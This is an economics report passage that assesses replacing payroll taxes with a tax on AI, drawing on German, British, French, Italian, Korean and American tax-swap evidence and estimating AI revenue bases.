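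Suppose a worker earned €30,000 and used 1,200 litres of petrol and 3,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. By 2003 the higher taxes cost this worker about €256 a year before VAT, while the worker's half of the contribution cut saved €255. A worker without a car saved more from the cut than the higher taxes cost. An unemployed person who drove as much paid the same taxes but saved nothing from the contribution cut.

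The cut was easy to miss because an ageing population and a weak economy were pushing contributions up. The contribution rate fell only from 20.3% in 1998 to 19.5% in 2005, but without the reform it would have reached at least 21.2%. In a 2004 survey, only a quarter of respondents believed that the reform shifted taxes from work to energy and created jobs.

Many manufacturers paid almost no tax on the last unit of energy they used. Until 2002, a manufacturer whose energy taxes came to more than 1.2 times its saving on pension contributions got the excess back. From 2003, the government refunded 95% of anything above the saving. In 2003, the refund applied to 80% of manufacturers' electricity use and cut the tax on an extra kilowatt-hour from an already reduced 1.23 cents to about 0.06 cents.

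*The Resumption of the Ecological Tax Reform*, a critique from the German research institute ZEW, explains that the original refund let new energy-intensive manufacturers lower their energy tax by reducing staff. If employing someone saved such a firm €250 in pension contributions, the limit on its energy tax rose by €300, so the firm lost €50. A similar limit on AI taxes would discourage hiring at the firms that use AI most.

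Kohlhaas (2005), in *Gesamtwirtschaftliche Effekte der ökologischen Steuerreform*, estimated the reform's wider effects by simulating the German economy with and without it.

| Change compared with no reform | 2000 | 2003 | 2010 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Employment | +0.76% | +0.76% | +0.46% |
| Output (GDP) | +0.47% | +0.45% | +0.13% |
| Investment | +2.21% | +0.51% | −1.49% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | −1.33% | −2.39% | −3.10% |

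Knigge and Görlach credit the reform with an employment gain of about 250,000 people in 2003, but this number comes from the simulation, not from employment records. Bach, Kohlhaas and colleagues (2003) had already found small job gains with two models in *Auswirkungen und Perspektiven der Ökologischen Steuerreform in Deutschland*. Later modelling put the gain at about 114,000 jobs between 1999 and 2010.

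The number of jobs depends heavily on how wages respond. In Kohlhaas's model,

wage = last year's wage × (1 + inflation + productivity growth) × (employment / normal employment)^ε.

The results in the table assume that wages do not respond to higher employment (ε = 0). When Kohlhaas sets ε at 0.3, the gains in jobs and output largely disappear after the first few years. If employment were 0.76% above normal, pay would rise by an extra 0.23% a year, which would use up the employers' saving of 0.85% of pay within four years. The contribution cut would then reach workers as higher wages instead of creating jobs.

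In the simulation for 2003, prices rise in every sector outside energy, by 0.14% for consumer goods and 0.95% for services. Service firms saved more on contributions because they employ many people, but they did not qualify for the manufacturers' refund. A payroll tax cut may therefore not lower prices even in labour-intensive sectors if the new tax also falls heavily on them.

Germany has kept the energy taxes. In *Ecological Tax Revenue Still Yields Lower Pension Contributions and Higher Pensions Today*, Bach, Buslei and colleagues (2019) estimate that the taxes raised about €20 billion a year and kept the pension contribution rate 1.2 percentage points lower. Revenue had grown by only about 7% since 2003, probably because the taxes are fixed amounts per litre or kilowatt-hour and do not rise with prices or wages. Revenue from a fixed charge per token would grow faster as long as AI use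 kept growing quickly.

Retired people also benefited, because German pensions rise faster when contribution rates fall. Pensions were 1.5% higher in 2019 than they would have been without the reform. Middle-income employees gained too, while low-income households and long-distance commuters lost.

### Britain's climate change levy

In April 2001, Britain introduced a tax on the electricity, gas and coal that businesses use, and cut employers' National Insurance contributions by 0.3 percentage points. The tax added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. A firm that paid the full rate gained if its energy bill was less than 2% of its taxable wage bill, because 0.3% of its wages was then more than 15% of its energy bill. By the same calculation, a firm facing a 10% AI tax and a one-point payroll tax cut would gain if its AI spending was less than 10% of its wage bill.

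Ministers expected the UK's climate change levy to raise £1 billion in its first year, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. Hansard's *Climate Change Levy* puts the actual receipts at £551 million and the value of the cut in employers' National Insurance contributions at about £1 billion. Employers as a group therefore saved about £450 million more from the cut than they paid in levy that year, and the government had to cover the difference.

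A study by the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics had predicted about 14,000 extra jobs in 2002, according to edie's *Debate heats up over economic effects of Climate Change Levy*. In *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014) later measured the levy's effects by comparing manufacturing plants that paid it in full with plants that received an 80% discount for agreeing to energy or emissions targets.

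Plants chose whether to apply for the discount, so those that received it may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected jobs. Martin and colleagues accounted for this by using the eligibility rules, which depended on older pollution regulations. Over the first three years, the full levy sharply reduced electricity use but had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or plant closures. The test could have missed small job losses.

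Unlike the German job figures, these results are measurements, but they cover only the tax side of the swap. Plants in both groups received the contribution cut, so comparing them cannot show whether the cut raised wages or created jobs.

The government soon reversed the cut. Hansard (2000) records the plan to reduce employers' contributions by 0.3 points in 2001 and by another 0.1 points in 2002, when a levy on quarried rock, sand and gravel began. The rate fell from 12.2% to 11.8%. In April 2003 the government raised it to 12.8% to help pay for the health service and kept the climate change levy. Workers could similarly end up with both an AI tax and the old payroll tax if a later government needed money.

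### Germany's VAT rise and "fiscal devaluation"

In January 2007, Germany raised its standard VAT rate from 16% to 19% and cut unemployment insurance contributions from 6.5% to 4.2% of pay. One of the three extra VAT points paid for part of the contribution cut, and savings in the unemployment insurance system paid for the rest. The other two points went into public budgets.

For a worker who earned €30,000 and spent €15,000 on goods taxed at the standard rate, one point of VAT cost up to €129 a year. The matching one-point cut in contributions saved the worker €150 and the employer the same amount, so the worker came out ahead on that part of the reform. But the full VAT rise cost up to €388 and the whole contribution cut saved €345, so the worker could lose up to €43 a year overall.

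According to the Bundesbank's *Monthly Report* (2008), prices of the affected goods would have risen by 2.6% if sellers had passed on the whole VAT rise at once. Consumers bore an estimated 73% of the tax through higher prices, and almost half of the effect came before January 2007. The government had announced the rise more than a year before that. The economist Samina Sultan also found early price increases in a study of a German VAT reform, but the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

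*Estimating VAT Pass Through* (Benedek, De Mooij and colleagues, 2015) compared VAT changes in 17 euro countries. Consumers bore about 100% of changes in the standard rate, but only about 30% of changes in reduced rates, which apply to selected goods. If AI companies raised prices ahead of a tax, workers would start paying for the swap before their payroll taxes fell.

The German reform's effect on jobs is harder to determine. Employment grew strongly in 2007, but the economy was booming and the government had recently overhauled unemployment benefits. The contribution cut lasted, and the contribution rate is now 2.6%.

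Economists call a shift from payroll taxes to VAT a "fiscal devaluation", because it can have the same effect on trade as a fall in the value of a country's currency. Suppose a German washing machine costs €500 to make, including €250 in labour costs. If a payroll tax cut lowers those labour costs by 2%, the manufacturer can sell the machine abroad for €495. Germany charges the higher VAT on imported washing machines but not on exported ones.

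Emmanuel Farhi, Gita Gopinath and Oleg Itskhoki showed that a VAT rise and a payroll tax cut can together reproduce the effects of a currency devaluation when wages or prices are slow to adjust. Ruud de Mooij and Michael Keen estimated from rich-country data that this swap could improve the trade balance of euro countries considerably in the short run, but that the improvement would eventually disappear. The gain comes partly at the expense of trading partners, so if all countries made the same swap, their gains would largely cancel out.

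Unlike a fiscal devaluation, an AI tax would raise the cost of exports, because exporters that used AI would bear the tax and could not reclaim it. Foreign firms could sell the country goods made with untaxed AI. To copy a fiscal devaluation, the government would have to refund the tax on exports and charge it on imports, which would require estimating how much AI went into each product.

### The "machine tax" debate

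In the 1970s and 1980s, some politicians and trade unionists in Germany and Austria worried that automation would shrink the wage bill that funded social insurance. They proposed basing employers' contributions on value added instead of wages. A firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms, which covers wages, profits, interest and depreciation.

Suppose a cleaning company and an automated factory each have €10 million in value added. The cleaning company pays €8 million in wages and the factory pays €3 million. With a 20% contribution on wages, the cleaning company owes €1.6 million and the factory owes €0.6 million. An 11% contribution on value added raises the same total, but each firm owes €1.1 million. The change shifts €0.5 million of the tax from the cleaning company to the factory and doesn't require a definition of a robot.

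Alfred Dallinger, a trade unionist who became Austria's social affairs minister in 1980, put the idea up for debate. According to the Austrian magazine Quart (2016), he wanted a more durable source of funding for the welfare state, not extra revenue. Opponents called the plan a "machine tax" and Dallinger a machine-wrecker. The term "machine tax" was misleading because wages would have remained a large part of the tax base. Neither country adopted the plan.

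Rented AI would reduce an employer's value added in a way that factory robots did not, because an AI subscription counts as a purchase from another firm, while a robot's depreciation stays in its owner's value added. If an employer replaced a worker paid €50,000 with an AI service costing €30,000, its contributions would fall by €10,000 under the 20% contribution on wages, but by only €3,300 under the 11% contribution on value added. The government would recover that €3,300 only if the AI seller's value added were taxable in the same country.

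### France's study of the same idea

A French government report recommended a contribution on value added in 1997. Malinvaud (1998), in *Les cotisations sociales à la charge des employeurs*, concluded that such a contribution would probably do less for employment in the long run than a payroll tax cut funded by VAT or by the CSG, a tax on most kinds of income. The Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi (2006), an official advisory council on employment, issued an opinion on the plan after President Jacques Chirac revived the idea in January 2006.

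According to the Conseil d'analyse économique's *Contributions sur le projet d'élargissement de l'assiette des cotisations sociales employeurs*, a two-point cut in employers' contributions would have cost €8.6 billion, and a 0.91% contribution on value added would have paid for it. These figures imply a wage bill of €430 billion and total value added of about €945 billion. Since value added includes wages, at least €3.9 billion of the new contribution, or about 45% of the cut, would still have applied to wages.

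The employment council rejected the plan in a draft opinion, which a member of parliament quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 101670*. The council thought a contribution on value added could harm investment and drive production abroad while doing little for jobs. It also saw a risk that the plan would break European law.

The council also had doubts about using VAT. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 101814*, the council expected job gains only if firms reduced their profit margins or if wages and benefits did not rise with prices. In the second case, employers would hire more people because the VAT rise had lowered real wages.

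France did not adopt the contribution on value added. In early 2012 it passed a law to raise VAT and cut employers' contributions, but a new government repealed the law before the VAT rise took effect.

### Italy's tax on value added

Italy put a similar plan into practice in January 1998. Its new regional tax, IRAP, applied to firms' value added after depreciation, at a standard rate of 4.25%. Firms owed it even when they made a loss. The reform abolished health service contributions, a local income tax and several other business taxes (Mondaq, 1998).

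One aim of the reform was to make labour cheaper and raise employment, but Leccisotti (2000), in *L'Irap*, concluded that labour costs would at best stay the same or increase slightly. Employers benefited less because IRAP, unlike most of the abolished taxes, was not deductible from taxable profit. At the 37% profit tax of the time, a deductible charge of €100 cost a profitable firm €63 after tax, while €100 of IRAP cost the full €100.

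The same issue would arise in the United States, where firms deduct their half of payroll taxes from taxable profit. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, cutting that half by a dollar saves a profitable firm 79 cents. If firms could not deduct the AI tax, each dollar of it would cost them the full dollar. For each dollar swapped, the government would gain 21 cents in corporate tax, which it would have to add to the payroll tax cut to keep the swap revenue-neutral.

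In *La riforma del 1998 E la domanda effettiva di lavoro*, Gregorelli, Panteghini and Sonedda modelled how the reform affected both hours and the number of employees. They found that it encouraged firms to use existing staff more intensively instead of hiring. In their simulation of manufacturers in the city of Brescia, the IRAP rate would have had to fall below 3% to match the situation before the reform.

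The reform did more to even out the taxation of investment. Bordignon, Giannini and Panteghini found in *Corporate Taxation in Italy* that it closed the gaps in tax treatment between different assets and between different sources of finance. The American tax system, by contrast, still favours machines bought with borrowed money.

*Ancora sulle questioni dell'IRAP* (2015), a study of company accounts by region and sector, finds evidence that firms passed some of IRAP on to their customers. It also finds signs of lower investment in regions that raised the rate. The evidence that customers bore some of the tax is weaker than a direct comparison of prices would be, because company accounts do not show what each customer paid.

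Italy later removed most labour costs from IRAP. Since 2015, firms have been able to deduct the full cost of permanent employees, so the tax now applies mainly to profits and interest. The change made it cheaper to employ people but removed much of the broad tax base that had made the original swap possible.

### How AI differs from energy

Energy taxes raise money reliably because people and firms have few close substitutes for energy. When fuel duty rose by 10% in Germany, households used only about 1.8% less motor fuel. A firm can save energy with better machines or insulation, but it can't do an accountant's work by using more energy. It may be able to do that work with AI, so replacing payroll taxes with an AI tax would change the cost of both the accountant and the AI.

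Suppose a task costs a firm $105 if a person does it, including $7.50 in payroll tax, and $100 if AI does it. Neither a $3 tax on the AI nor a $3 payroll tax cut would change the firm's choice on its own. Together they would make the person cheaper, at $102 compared with $103.

If the worker would otherwise have had no job, the government would collect the remaining $4.50 in payroll tax instead of $3 in AI tax. If the worker would have found another job at the same pay, the government would collect the $4.50 either way and lose the $3. An AI tax could therefore protect more jobs per dollar than an energy tax, but it would be a less reliable way to pay for the payroll tax cut.

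Falling prices would add to this problem if the tax were a fixed charge. In Kohlhaas's model, Germany's energy taxes had less effect in 2001 and 2002 partly because import prices had jumped, which made the tax a smaller share of the cost of energy. AI prices could fall instead, making the tax a larger share. A 10-cent charge on a service that costs $1.00 before tax is a 10% tax, but it becomes a 50% tax if the price falls to 20 cents. Firms would then have more reason to avoid taxed AI, even if the government never raised the charge.

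## Whether taxing machines lowers wages and jobs

When a tax leads firms to use less AI, wages can rise or fall. People keep some of the tasks that AI would have taken over, which supports their pay. But production costs more, so firms sell less and need fewer workers for other tasks. In the formula for workers' gain, ω is the net wage loss per dollar of AI tax, so it is negative if the tax raises wages.

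In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) call these forces the displacement effect and the productivity effect. Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, each costing $10 when a person does it, and customers spend $100,000 a year on the product whatever its price. Then a robot becomes able to do one of the tasks for $7.

| Situation | Cost per product | Products sold | Tasks done by people |
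|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No robot | $100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Robot, no tax | $97 | 1,031 | 9,278 |
| Robot, $2 tax per task | $99 | 1,010 | 9,091 |
| Robot, $4 tax per task | $100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The $2 tax is the worst for workers. It is too low to make the firm give the task back to a person, but it still raises the price and reduces sales. The $4 tax restores all the work but collects nothing, because the firm stops using the robot. Replacing payroll taxes requires revenue, which has to come from firms that keep using AI after the tax, and at those firms the tax protects no one's tasks.

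Across many firms, the balance depends on how easily machines replace people. If wages stay the same and firms pass on their costs,

change in jobs (%) = machines' share of costs × (σ − η) × rise in the cost of machines (%),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, and η is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose machines make up 20% of costs, η is 1.5 and a tax makes machines 10% more expensive. If σ is 3, firms want 3% more workers. If σ is 0.5, they want 2% fewer. Where workers are scarce, more of this change appears in pay than in jobs.

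In Albrecht's model of mobile capital, by contrast, a tax on capital hurts workers at any value of σ. The model has one kind of worker, and savers supply every kind of capital at a fixed return, so competition eventually passes the savings from cheaper machines on to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo's basic model holds the supply of other capital, such as buildings, fixed, so the owners of that capital can keep much of the gain from robots while displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs. A tax on machines could therefore help displaced workers for some years and still lower average wages in the long run.

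Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds that AI lowers wages only if it replaces labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Otherwise AI raises wages, and a tax that slowed its use would lower them. But estimates based on earlier technology may be too low for AI that can do most of a job on its own.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit for automation

The closest thing to a real test of a robot tax is South Korea's cut in its tax credit for automation equipment, which firms receive on top of normal deductions. In 2018 the government lowered the credit from 5% to 3% of the equipment's cost for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones. Small firms kept their 7% credit. A medium-sized firm that bought a $100,000 robot owed $2,000 more in tax, which raised the robot's after-tax cost by about 2.6%.

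*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compared industries and firms before and after Korea cut the tax credit. Braun's *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026) includes a later version of the same study. After the cut, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots than the same industries in Japan, allowing for earlier differences between the two countries. Within Korea, installations fell most in industries where more firms lost part of the credit.

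A 30% fall is a very large response to a 2.6% price rise, and the cut to the credit may not explain all of it. The same government also cut other tax breaks for large companies, including the credit for safety equipment. The firm-level results raise the same doubt. Investment at affected firms fell by about 3% of their total assets relative to similar unaffected firms, but fewer than a quarter of large manufacturers had claimed the credit. If only a quarter of affected firms responded, their investment must have fallen by about 11% of assets, yet the average firm in the sample invested only 6%. Firms that claimed the credit probably invested more than average, but perhaps not by enough to explain the gap.

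The table shows how employment and total staff costs changed at affected firms relative to similar unaffected firms. Braun uses a firm's size and age to judge how easily it can raise money.

| Affected firms | Employees | Total staff costs |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |
| Older and larger, with easier access to finance | +4% | +1% (not significant) |
| Younger and smaller, with less access to finance | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |

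The 2025 abstract reports that affected firms increased employment, but in the 2026 version only firms with easier access to finance did so. Those firms did not reduce their total investment. The firms that did reduce it, by about 5% of assets, did not increase employment. These results fit the idea that firms with easier access to finance replaced robots with workers and other equipment, but the data do not show how many robots each firm bought.

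Firms with easier access to finance also increased their sales by about 6% and earned higher profits. Braun concludes that the credit had encouraged wasteful investment in robots. In that case, removing part of a subsidy did little harm to output, but a tax on machines that receive no subsidy could do more harm.

The study has no direct data on wages. The average cost per employee fell by about 3% at the firms that hired more people, and Braun suggests the new workers were lower paid. But the estimate for total staff costs is imprecise, with a 95% range from −2% to +5%, so it doesn't show whether existing workers' pay changed. Dongik Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach studied the same reform in *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax*. According to Braun, they found employment rose by 3.8% at firms with revenue of 50 to 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell.

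Neither result gives a value for ω. If affected firms hired people away from unaffected ones, comparing the two groups would overstate the gain in jobs. Comparing firms within Korea would also miss any effect the reform had on wages across the whole country.

### American write-offs for equipment

Since 2001, the United States has done the opposite of taxing machines by letting firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner. If machines mainly replace people, this should have reduced factory employment. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, using census data on manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. Tax rules make some industries deduct similar equipment over more years than others, so those industries benefit more from faster deductions. The researchers compared the third of plants that benefited most with the rest.

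| Outcome at the plants that benefited most, by 2011 | Change compared with other plants |
|---|---:|
| Capital | +7.8% |
| Employment | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other workers | +8.1% |
| Average earnings | −2.7% |

Cheaper equipment lowered the plants' costs, and they expanded. Curtis and colleagues estimate that this growth accounts for about 90% of the increase in production workers. They estimate σ at −0.44 for production workers and 0.73 for other staff. The negative value means that plants use more production workers when they use more machines. With the earlier values for the other terms, a 10% tax on this kind of equipment would reduce demand for production workers by about 4%.

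Average earnings fell because the plants hired more young and less educated workers, who tend to earn less. After allowing for this, earnings did not change. More equipment created jobs without raising pay, and Curtis and colleagues found no gain in productivity either. These findings count against critics of a robot tax who expect lower investment to reduce wages, and equally against supporters who expect cheaper machines to eliminate jobs.

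Wages might still have risen at every plant in an area, because plants compete for the same workers. *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, by Garrett, Ohrn and Suarez Serrato, compared counties to check for this and also found more jobs but no increase in average earnings. The write-offs cost about $53,000 per additional job.

The estimate that capital tax cuts create a job for every $53,000 weakens the employment case for a swap. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's estimates of the tax revenue lost per additional job imply that moving $1 billion of tax from labour to capital would create about 21,800 jobs and eliminate about 6,100. At $53,000 per job, the swap would instead eliminate about 18,900, reducing the net gain from about 15,600 jobs to 2,900. The comparison is rough because one estimate comes from a model and the other from data on counties, which may have drawn some jobs from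 elsewhere.

### Why robots and other equipment can have different effects

Acemoglu and Restrepo found much worse effects from industrial robots. They compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They measured each area's exposure to robots by its mix of industries and how quickly those industries had adopted robots in European countries ahead of the United States. Using European adoption rates helps separate the effect of better robots from that of local problems that might have led firms to automate.

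Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's wages by 0.77% and the share of its people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points. Other areas gained from cheaper goods and higher profits, so the national estimates are smaller, at 0.42% for wages and 0.2 points for employment. For a thousand workers who earn $50,000 each, a 0.42% fall in pay comes to $210,000 a year, far more than a government could plausibly collect each year from one robot. A tax that prevented such robots would therefore have a strongly negative ω.

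Factories that install robots may take business from their rivals, which could explain part of the difference between this result and the one for write-offs. Suppose a factory installs robots, takes orders from nearby rivals and hires 10 people, while the rivals lay off 15. A comparison of factories would show that the one with robots grew, but the area has lost five jobs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Garrett and colleagues found that write-offs increased employment across whole counties.

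The kind of machine matters more. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no harm to wages or jobs from information technology or from equipment other than robots. Robots made up less than 0.3% of equipment investment worldwide, according to research that Curtis and colleagues cite, so tax write-offs mostly subsidized other equipment. A new furnace needs someone to run it, while a welding robot does the work a welder used to do. However, Curtis and colleagues found larger job gains in the industries most likely to adopt robots, which does not fit this explanation.

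The effects of robots may also have changed over time. John Chung and Yong Suk Lee found that early losses of jobs and pay in the United States later reversed, according to *Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16* (2023), from the technology policy think tank ITIF. In *Automation and Taxation* (2022), Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis found that robots reduced income from labour in 19 European countries before 2008 but had no clear effect afterwards. They also found that information technology reduced total employment but raised wages in the earlier period.

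### What happens to wages when corporate taxes rise

The best evidence on how business taxes affect wages comes from Germany, where each municipality sets its own local business tax rate. In *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (2018), Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch used 6,800 rate changes over 20 years and found that workers bore about half of the burden. In a summary on an LSE blog, they put the share at 51% and list Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar's 2016 study among those with similar results.

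The total burden is larger than the revenue, because firms also lose money when they change their plans to avoid the tax. This extra cost is about 30% of revenue, according to the summary. Each euro collected therefore costs €1.30, and workers bear 51% of that, or about 66 cents.

An AI tax could affect wages less than a profit tax would, because a firm can reduce the AI tax it owes by giving tasks back to people. A profit tax gives the firm no similar reason to hire.

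The German tax also varied between towns. A firm selling nationwide could not easily raise its prices when its tax rose, because it competed with firms whose tax had not changed. A national AI tax would affect competing firms together, so they would pass more of it on to customers. Workers might then bear a similar amount through higher prices (ρA) instead of lower wages (ω), so adding the German 66 cents to a full rise in prices would overstate their burden.

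### Moving data centres or moving the work

A company can avoid a national tax on data centres by building them in another country. *Tax Competition for Automation Capital* (Kato and Loebbing, 2023) models two governments that compete for such investment. In the model, when automation capital can move between countries, governments tax it less and labour more, which is the opposite of replacing payroll taxes with a robot tax.

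Losing a data centre does not necessarily make other workers less productive. If an AI company moves its computers from Virginia to Canada, Virginia loses construction work and tax revenue, but an accountant in Ohio can still use the same AI over the internet. Relocation therefore threatens the revenue from a data centre tax more than it threatens most workers' wages. A factory robot is different, because it has to be where the factory is.

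Firms can avoid a tax on domestic AI use by moving the work abroad. Suppose an American insurer uses AI to process claims for $1.00 each, and a tax raises this to $1.20. A foreign contractor using untaxed AI could do the same work for $1.10. The insurer would save 10 cents per claim, the government would collect no tax on that work, and the people in the United States who checked the AI's work might lose their jobs. Taxing imported services that rely on AI would prevent this, but the government would need to know how much AI the contractor had used.

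ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026) argues that slower automation does not protect a country's jobs in the long run, because investment moves to places where productivity grows faster. The Korean tax credit study cannot test this, because its firm data cover only South Korea.

### Has AI replaced workers so far?

Early evidence on AI shows the same split between individual firms and whole regions. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, found that Korean firms employed more people after adopting either AI or robots, although the first new jobs were temporary. Only AI raised output per worker, and it also reduced labour's share of income.

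Pay can rise even when labour's share of output falls. If AI raises a firm's output per worker by 10% and lowers labour's share from 60% to 57%, pay per worker still rises by 4.5%. A tax that stopped the firm from using AI would prevent that raise.

*The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies* (Aum and Shin, 2025) compared Korean regions. Highly skilled workers and women fared worse in regions more exposed to digital technology, including AI, especially in services outside the technology sector. Earlier waves of computers and robots had mainly hurt less skilled men in manufacturing. Within technology services, employment of highly skilled workers fell while job adverts for them increased, which suggests that employers wanted different skills.

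These results come from one country and cover several technologies, so they are weak evidence about a tax on today's AI systems. Still, they suggest that such a tax might benefit workers whose jobs AI could take over, while lowering pay for those who use AI to get more done.

### A range for ω

The evidence does not support a single value for ω. For a tax on AI use that sellers pass on in higher prices, zero is a reasonable central estimate, because more equipment did not raise average pay in the American studies and the Korean tax change had no measurable effect on total staff costs. If AI mostly resembles industrial robots, ω could be negative. For a tax on data centres or AI profits that companies cannot pass on to customers, the German figure of 0.66 is a better guide, though 1 is possible if capital is very mobile.

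The table shows what these values would mean for workers if the other terms in the formula kept their original illustrative values. The value of −0.2 is only an illustration.

| Effect of the new tax | ρA | ω | Workers' gain per dollar swapped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Higher prices, and wages rise as people keep more tasks | 1 | −0.2 | 44 cents |
| Higher prices, no effect on wages | 1 | 0 | 24 cents |
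| Same prices, wages fall as after German business tax rises | 0 | 0.66 | 18 cents |
| Same prices, wages fall by the full amount of the tax | 0 | 1 | −16 cents |

The second and third rows are close, so workers as a group lose about the same amount whether the tax raises prices or lowers wages. Higher prices, unlike lower wages, also affect people without jobs.

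## How large a payroll tax cut an AI tax could finance, and for whom

Even if workers gain a lot from each dollar swapped, the swap does little for them if an AI tax raises little money. US payroll taxes will bring in about $1.8 trillion in 2026, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026), compared with $404 billion from corporate taxes. Dividing the payroll tax total by the combined rate of 15.3% gives about $118 billion for each percentage point.

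Cutting the Social Security rate by one point costs less than cutting the Medicare rate by one point, because only the Social Security tax has an earnings ceiling. If about 83% of earnings fall below that ceiling, the Social Security cut costs about $113 billion and the Medicare cut about $136 billion. Both figures are slightly too high because the $1.8 trillion includes unemployment insurance taxes, so $110 billion is a reasonable round figure for one point of Social Security tax.

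### How much AI there is to tax

Estimates of the "AI market" differ by a factor of 40 because they cover different kinds of spending. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares several for 2025. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that American businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI. The research firm Gartner forecast $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide, including hardware. A 10% tax would appear to raise $148 billion on Gartner's figure, enough to cut payroll taxes by more than a percentage point, but only $3.7 billion on Menlo's.

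A tax on AI sales applies to what customers pay. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that worldwide generative AI sales were approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about $105 billion of that. By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

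These are run rates, which scale recent sales up to a full year, so they overstate a fast-growing company's taxable sales. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's actual revenue at $33.2 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. A 10% tax would have collected $3.3 billion in those nine months, not the $6.1 billion that the October run rate implies. Run rates can also be wrong. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's at $50 billion in October, about $20 billion below earlier reports.

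Most of these totals are worldwide. The table assumes American sales of $100 billion a year, half the world total. That assumption is rough but plausible, because Menlo's figure of $37 billion leaves out households and is a year old.

| Tax on AI sales | Revenue | Cut in the combined payroll tax rate | Total saving on a $60,000 salary | Sales needed for a one-point cut |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
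| 3% | $3 billion | 0.03 points | $16 | $3.7 trillion |
| 10% | $10 billion | 0.09 points | $55 | $1.1 trillion |
| 20% | $20 billion | 0.18 points | $109 | $550 billion |

The saving on a $60,000 salary combines the employer's and worker's savings and doesn't account for any rise in prices. Even if the United States could tax every AI sale in the world, a 20% tax would pay for a payroll tax cut of less than 0.4 percentage points. Replacing payroll taxes entirely with a 20% AI tax would require $9 trillion in annual AI sales, more than a quarter of American GDP.

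Lawmakers could enlarge the tax base by taxing the same work more than once. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* follows $100 that a customer pays for the coding tool Cursor. About $60 goes to an AI developer such as Anthropic, and about $30 of that goes to a cloud company for computing power. A 10% tax on final sales would collect $10, while a 10% tax at all three stages would collect about $19 from the same payment.

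Exempting businesses, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, would shrink the tax base instead. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the investment data company PitchBook (2026). If that share held across the market, a 10% tax on household use would raise only $2 billion a year. The token tax that least harms production could therefore finance almost no payroll tax cut.

Spending on data centres is much larger than AI sales. The biggest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $690 billion in 2026, and Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing capacity. A 10% tax on the $690 billion would collect about $69 billion, enough to cut the payroll tax by about 0.6 percentage points. But some of that money pays for buildings abroad or for computing unrelated to AI, and the companies could cut back. Investment at this level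 also depends on sales that have not happened yet, and the payroll tax cut would lose its funding when the construction boom ended.

### How soon AI sales could pay for a one-point cut

AI sales are still growing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together more than quadrupled their revenue in 2025, and it had grown another 3.5-fold by August 2026. This pace may continue, or growth may slow, perhaps to the 20 to 30% a year of mature technology companies, according to You and Bye. The table shows how long American AI sales would take to grow from $100 billion to the level at which a tax on them could finance a one-point payroll tax cut. It ignores wage growth, which raises the cost of each point over time.

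| Growth in AI sales | 3% tax | 10% tax | 20% tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Triple every year | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Double every year | 5.2 years | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 25% a year | 16 years | 11 years | 8 years |

A substantial swap could therefore become affordable before 2030, or not until well into the 2040s. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and even the slower rate would more than quadruple sales in a year if it continued. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and that customers were moving to cheaper and simpler models.

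Existing taxes might raise more money than a new AI tax. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, estimate that rapid AI growth could increase federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030. The top estimate would pay for a payroll tax cut of almost two percentage points without an AI tax, but Congress would have many other uses for the money.

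### Why the swap would not stay revenue-neutral

Even if Congress set an AI tax to replace exactly the revenue lost to a payroll tax cut in the first year, falling AI prices could soon leave a shortfall. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If prices fell at the same rate, customers would have to triple their use each year just to keep AI sales, and the revenue from a percentage tax on them, constant.

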